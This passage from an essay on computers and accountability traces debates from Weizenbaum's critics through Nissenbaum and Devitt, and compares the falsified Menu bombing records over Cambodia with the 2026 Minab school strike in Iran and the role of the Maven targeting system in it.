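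The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, also at Stanford, agreed with Weizenbaum about the moral danger but not about the remedy. He e-mailed his review to the computer scientist John McCarthy in March 1976. The New York Times had accepted it but, as far as he knew, never printed it. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Lederberg warned that "lazy delegation to machines" or deference to "super-human abstractions" could help to bring about another holocaust. He still wanted programs to become more complex than people could write out in detail, because he doubted that people could solve some problems any other way. He thought such a program should be treated as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience", rather than trusted because its designers were clever.

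Lederberg's test is closer to the check that the Menu records required, because it involves comparing the computer's records with what happened in the world. This would have meant comparing the listed strikes with photographs of the ground or with the coordinates the radar crews had used. Menu's organisers had made both comparisons very difficult by restricting reconnaissance to a covert unit and burning the radar papers. Lederberg, however, was thinking about programs that might go wrong, not about officials who would destroy the evidence.

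McCarthy, who had co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and later moved to Stanford, was the harshest of the three. According to Smithsonian magazine, he called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and accused Weizenbaum of a "more-human-than-thou" attitude. He wrote that it would be moral to use computer psychotherapy if it cured people. He was angriest about Weizenbaum's suggestion that the Pentagon would use speech-recognition research to listen to telephone calls, which he called "biased, baseless, false" and apparently the product of "political malice". His outrage is odd for 1976, when the FBI's taps on officials and journalists over the Cambodia leak were recent history, though the FBI is not the Pentagon and those taps did not need speech recognition.

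Weizenbaum replied on 16 April in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He wrote that McCarthy had all but undone whatever merit the review had by repeatedly claiming that the book's positions came from a "new left" ideology, a label Weizenbaum likened to "pinko" and "commie". He had reason to complain, since whether an argument about who answers for a computer's output is right does not depend on its author's politics. A letter headed *Book-review complaint* (1977) called the book "profound and seminal" and said it was very unfortunate that McCarthy had reviewed it.

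Neither Buchanan nor Lederberg mentioned Cambodia, so neither commented on the mistake about how the false records arose. The passages Smithsonian magazine quotes from McCarthy do not mention it either. The reviewers were mostly interested in whether machines could think, whether machines should treat patients, and whether Weizenbaum had been fair to his colleagues. A few lines on military records were easy to overlook, particularly in a book that attacked several of the reviewers' friends by name.

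The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem reviewed the book in 1980. In Sarasin's summary, Lem held that the dangers Weizenbaum described lay in the global structures of power and not in the technology, so appeals to scientists' consciences were a distraction. This general objection applies rather well to Cambodia, where the trouble came from the demand for secrecy and not from the computers. Lem was less right about conscience, since Knight's letter brought the false records to light after the Air Force's chain of command and the committees of Congress had not.

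## Later uses in debates on automation and accountability, 1978–2026

Later writers on computers and responsibility seem to have repeated Weizenbaum's argument much more often than his Cambodian example. Even his student Ronni Rosenberg used only part of the example. Her 1980 thesis quoted Admiral Moorer's complaint about being a slave to computers and placed it "during the Vietnam era," but did not describe the false strike reports alongside it.

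She took the remark to prove that people feel in control of computers when they are not, and that they are "largely unjustified in transferring responsibility" to them. One sentence from an admiral is weak evidence for either claim. If Moorer was making an excuse, he had good reason to exaggerate how little control he had over the computers, and the remark would show only that officials find computers convenient to blame.

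Her observations about ordinary managers fit the Menu records better. She wrote that managers depend on the output of their information systems but have no time to supervise the collection of the data. A Pentagon analyst who used Hal Knight's strike reports was in the same position. Rosenberg also explained why program verification, the most rigorous technical remedy of the time, would not be enough. Verification proves mathematically that a program meets its written specification, but it cannot show that the specification expresses what people actually wanted. Her argument can be extended to the data, since a verified program would still have printed Knight's false locations.

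Rosenberg argued that because a large system has no identifiable authors, usually nobody feels directly responsible for its output, and accountability ends up "fundamentally nonexistent". One writer she discussed, Howard Thompson, wanted the computer to bear responsibility for its share of a joint decision, and Rosenberg asked what that could possibly mean. She then quoted a passage from the magazine Datamation in which Weizenbaum argued in 1979 that people who habitually speak of instruments as responsible for events come to see technology as an unstoppable force, and so excuse themselves from the consequences. The passage states explicitly the more careful reading of his 1972 claim that responsibility had evaporated.

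### Computer scientists and military work

By 1985 Weizenbaum was more concerned with the scientists who built computers than with the officials who believed their output. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview for an MIT newspaper, he said that even "the military" was a euphemism and that people should say the computer was "involved with killing people".

Weizenbaum described the excuses he heard from colleagues. Some said that science advanced by itself, or that someone else would do the work if they didn't. Others said that their tools were neutral and that they couldn't know how anyone would use them. Weizenbaum replied that this might be true in some ideal society, but that in the existing one the armed forces would obviously adopt a new computer technology. He also dismissed the promise of civilian by-products. A colleague had suggested in print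 that the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme might lead to televisions that changed channel on a spoken command. Weizenbaum said that doctors who wanted antitoxins would work on antitoxins and not on germ warfare. He admitted that when he helped design a banking system for the Bank of America, its social effects never occurred to him because the work was "just too much fun".

He did not mention Cambodia, and his new argument would not have fit it. The designer of a military database in the 1960s could foresee that officers would use it in a war, but could hardly foresee that a major would burn one set of coordinates and send in another. The people who ran the Menu bombing and supplied the data did wrong, not the people who built the machines.

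The 1980s debate centred on the builders because the Pentagon had begun to ask computer scientists for particular weapons. *Computing, research, and war*, an article in Communications of the ACM by academics at the University of California, Irvine, describes the $600 million Strategic Computing Program of 1983, which was meant to produce a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. In the same year President Reagan proposed the "Star Wars" defence against ballistic missiles. The academics, who taught an undergraduate course on military computing in 1987, argued that specialised knowledge gave computer scientists power and therefore obligations to society. They thought these obligations required open debate but did not require everyone to refuse military money. They said such debate was hard to sustain when researchers who took up these questions had trouble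 finding jobs.

Borenstein had mostly kept away from the military, although the Defense Department had paid for his graduate programme. In the fall of 1987, to his friends' amazement, he flew to Germany to advise a NATO working group on its computers (Borenstein 1989). His decision suggests a reasonable reply to Weizenbaum, that if armies are going to depend on computers anyway, someone who understands how people misuse them may do more good by helping than by staying away. But this reply is uncomfortably close to the excuse that someone else would do the work.

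Schaefer (1981), in *'Launch On Warning'*, came closer to addressing blame. She noted that "It's a computer problem" was becoming the standard answer to complaints about bills and bank statements. Her article was about launch on warning, the policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack and before the enemy's missiles land. Unlike an error on a bank statement, a missile launch cannot be reversed.

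These writers were worried about future weapons that might go wrong, so people falsifying records of past raids was not an obvious example for them. Judging from a small sample, histories of the field have not revived the case. In *The History of Digital Ethics*, Müller (2022) traces early computer ethics through professional codes, fears about nuclear technology and Norbert Wiener's warnings. His sections on the decades up to the 1970s mention neither Weizenbaum nor Cambodia. *The Limits of Computation*, an article comparing ELIZA with ChatGPT, does quote Weizenbaum's 1972 line that no human is responsible for "what the machine says", and uses it to discuss how people can contest a computer's decision, with chatbots as the main example.

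### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave a more precise account in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She argued that people were still responsible for harm, but that four barriers kept others from identifying them or let them avoid answering for it. One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The Cambodia case is well outside the setting she had in mind, and her barriers fit it unevenly.

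She called the first one "many hands". A person is normally to blame for a harm if he helped to cause it and was at fault, but when dozens of people contribute, there may be no one who clearly meets both conditions. In Menu, staff officers approved the cover target, planners on Guam merged the two requests, Knight wrote the false report, and someone else typed it into a computer. The problem usually arises because an organisation has divided up its work for ordinary reasons and then can't trace a failure, but Menu's organisers divided up the knowledge on purpose. Most of the people involved had no idea of the deception, and a determined investigator with access to the documents could have listed those who knew.

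Bugs are a barrier to accountability because programmers regard them as inevitable, so nobody has to answer for them. This does not fit Cambodia, where there is no sign that any program malfunctioned and the falsehood was deliberate. The closest parallel was the Pentagon spokesman's description of the 1973 figures as "a blunder", which made a decision sound like an accident.

Nissenbaum's third barrier to accountability, blaming the computer, applies to the Cambodia case only if Moorer was talking about the false records, because the Pentagon's spokesman did not use that excuse.

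Helen Nissenbaum uses "ownership without liability" to describe how software companies claim full legal rights over their programs while their licences disclaim responsibility for any damage. No software company was involved in the Cambodian deception. "Official secrecy" describes the Pentagon's role better, though the Pentagon could be said to have owned the records in a looser sense, since it decided who saw them and faced almost no consequences when they turned out to be false.

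Devitt (2022) opens a chapter on military AI with a quotation from Nissenbaum and worries about the people who have to work with these systems. Armies tend to blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", who commit crimes, or "mad apples", whom war has unbalanced. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whom the military has put in situations where they can no longer judge properly, for instance because software has taken over most of the judging. The public may then punish the operator and overlook those who built and deployed the system. This makes the operator a "moral crumple zone", like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

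Devitt holds that a person is to blame only if he understood the situation, could have intervened and was free to decide. Someone with bad information is not to blame unless he kept himself uninformed. By this test, the supply officers who used the Menu records are not to blame, while General Wheeler and Melvin Laird, who knew of the cover targets and approved them, have no such defence. Knight is harder to judge, because he knew what he was doing but was following orders.

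Researchers use interviews to reconstruct how people made critical decisions. Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to these interviews, so that a military can learn when its staff feel detached from a decision or unfairly burdened by it. This could help a commander who wants this information, but Knight's superiors apparently did not want it.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit an elementary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Other counts run as high as 175. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the investigative group Bellingcat identified an American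 Tomahawk missile in footage of the attack on the area, and The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. But the coordinates came from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military objective, according to the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog. Officers who receive outdated target information are supposed to check it against imagery from a second agency, but in this case they apparently did not check it thoroughly enough.

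American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir that combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior American officials who said that Maven picked out top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. The New York Times reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets.

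Accounts of Maven's part in this strike differ. Bloomberg reported that the system had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The headline of Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), from a partisan newsletter, is misleading, since the Bloomberg investigation it summarises lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Semafor also explains that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

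These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. If the database listed the building as military, Maven could have recommended it and a reviewer could have confirmed it from the same data, without any malfunction. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more damaging claim, made to CNN by three people, that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before using it.

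The public still does not know who approved the target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he did not identify anyone. The Pentagon has not published any Maven logs of the strike, so outsiders can't tell whether the system recorded the age of the data or whether the person who approved the strike could see it.

The official accounting has been slow. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. An investigation began that month, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been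 hit, but the administration had not directly accepted blame. In mid-October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). As of late October, the public record did not show that anyone had been held accountable for the strike.

### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with Cambodia does not come from the reporting on Minab, and it fails in one important respect. Knight and his superiors knew that the locations in their reports were false, while the accounts of Minab describe an old label that nobody corrected rather than a lie. If CNN's sources are right, however, officials ignored repeated warnings about old intelligence, so it was not quite an honest error. Their conduct would come close to what Devitt calls reckless, which is when a person can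 foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it.

The aftermath of the strike resembles Menu more than the strike does, because in both cases officials kept what they knew from the public. But in 2026 members of Congress knew that a report was being withheld and could demand it, whereas the Senate in March 1973 received a false print-out that looked complete.

The two cases also differ in when the computers were used. The Pentagon's file on Cambodia described raids that were already over, so a false entry could mislead a senator but could not cause a strike. Maven's data was used before the strike. In that respect, Minab is closer to Weizenbaum's poorly documented claim that computers had "effectively" chosen which Vietnamese hamlets to bomb. It also fits his example of a clock that keeps showing the wrong time, since the school's label was presumably right while the building was part of the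 base, and then wrong for ten years or more because nobody updated it.

The evidence that could have exposed the mistake was much easier to find in 2026 than the radar papers Knight had burned. At Minab, someone only had to find the school's website or compare an old satellite picture with a new one. Joshua Lederberg's advice to test programs against experience would have worked here. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, may explain why nobody looked, as Bloomberg's report of overreliance on AI suggests. Other possible explanations are the shortage of staff or haste, since the strike came in the first hours of a war.

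There is a good case that computers can make responsibility easier to trace. Taylor Owen and Ben Kiernan could map the bombing of Cambodia decades later, in *Bombs Over Cambodia*, because the Air Force's data had survived. A modern targeting system could keep far more, including the source and age of the data behind each recommendation, who approved it and how long that person spent on it. If the radar computers at Bien Hoa had automatically stored a copy of each night's coordinates where Knight could not reach it, his fires would have destroyed nothing important.

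Software might also catch the error in the first place. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Comparing thousands of old and new satellite images is a sensible job for a machine. But Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, so the military has yet to show that more AI would solve the problem.

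A log is useful for accountability only if the people it might incriminate cannot alter it and someone outside their chain of command can read it. Menu's organisers kept true reports but sent them only to officials who already knew the truth. Hudson points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after a strike gravely harms civilians. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants Congress to hold a hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants, including AI's role in choosing targets.

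The person who approves a target also needs the time and information to reject it. Otherwise investigators will find the name of whoever clicked last in the log, and may blame that officer for a label that others left uncorrected for a decade.
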